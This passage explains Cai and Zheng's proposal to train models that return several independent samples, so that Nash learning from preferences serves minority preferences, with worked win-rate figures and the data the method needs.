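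Drawing more samples from an existing model may not help. If 51% of people prefer A to every alternative, Nash learning always produces A, so drawing ten samples is no more useful to the other 49% than drawing one. For the 60/40 population and k = 2, the equilibrium policy gives A about 55% of the time and B about 45%. Two independent samples include both responses about half the time, and 76% of people are offered their favourite, compared with 60% if the model always gives A. A model that always gave one of each would offer everyone their favourite, but Cai and Zheng prefer independent samples because developers can train and run such a policy with existing methods.

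A policy trained to give several responses can be a poor choice when a user sees only one. If it is trained for k responses but gives ℓ, its guaranteed win rate is min(k, ℓ)/(k + 1). A policy trained for three responses that gives only one is therefore guaranteed a win rate of 25%, half of what Nash learning guarantees.

The approach needs no annotator identities, but pairwise labels are not enough for k above 1. Training has to estimate how often the same person prefers one response to all k others, so it needs data in which each person chooses from k + 1 responses. Cai and Zheng have not yet tested the method on language models. They acknowledge that users may not want to read many answers, and that an automatic selector could choose the wrong one.
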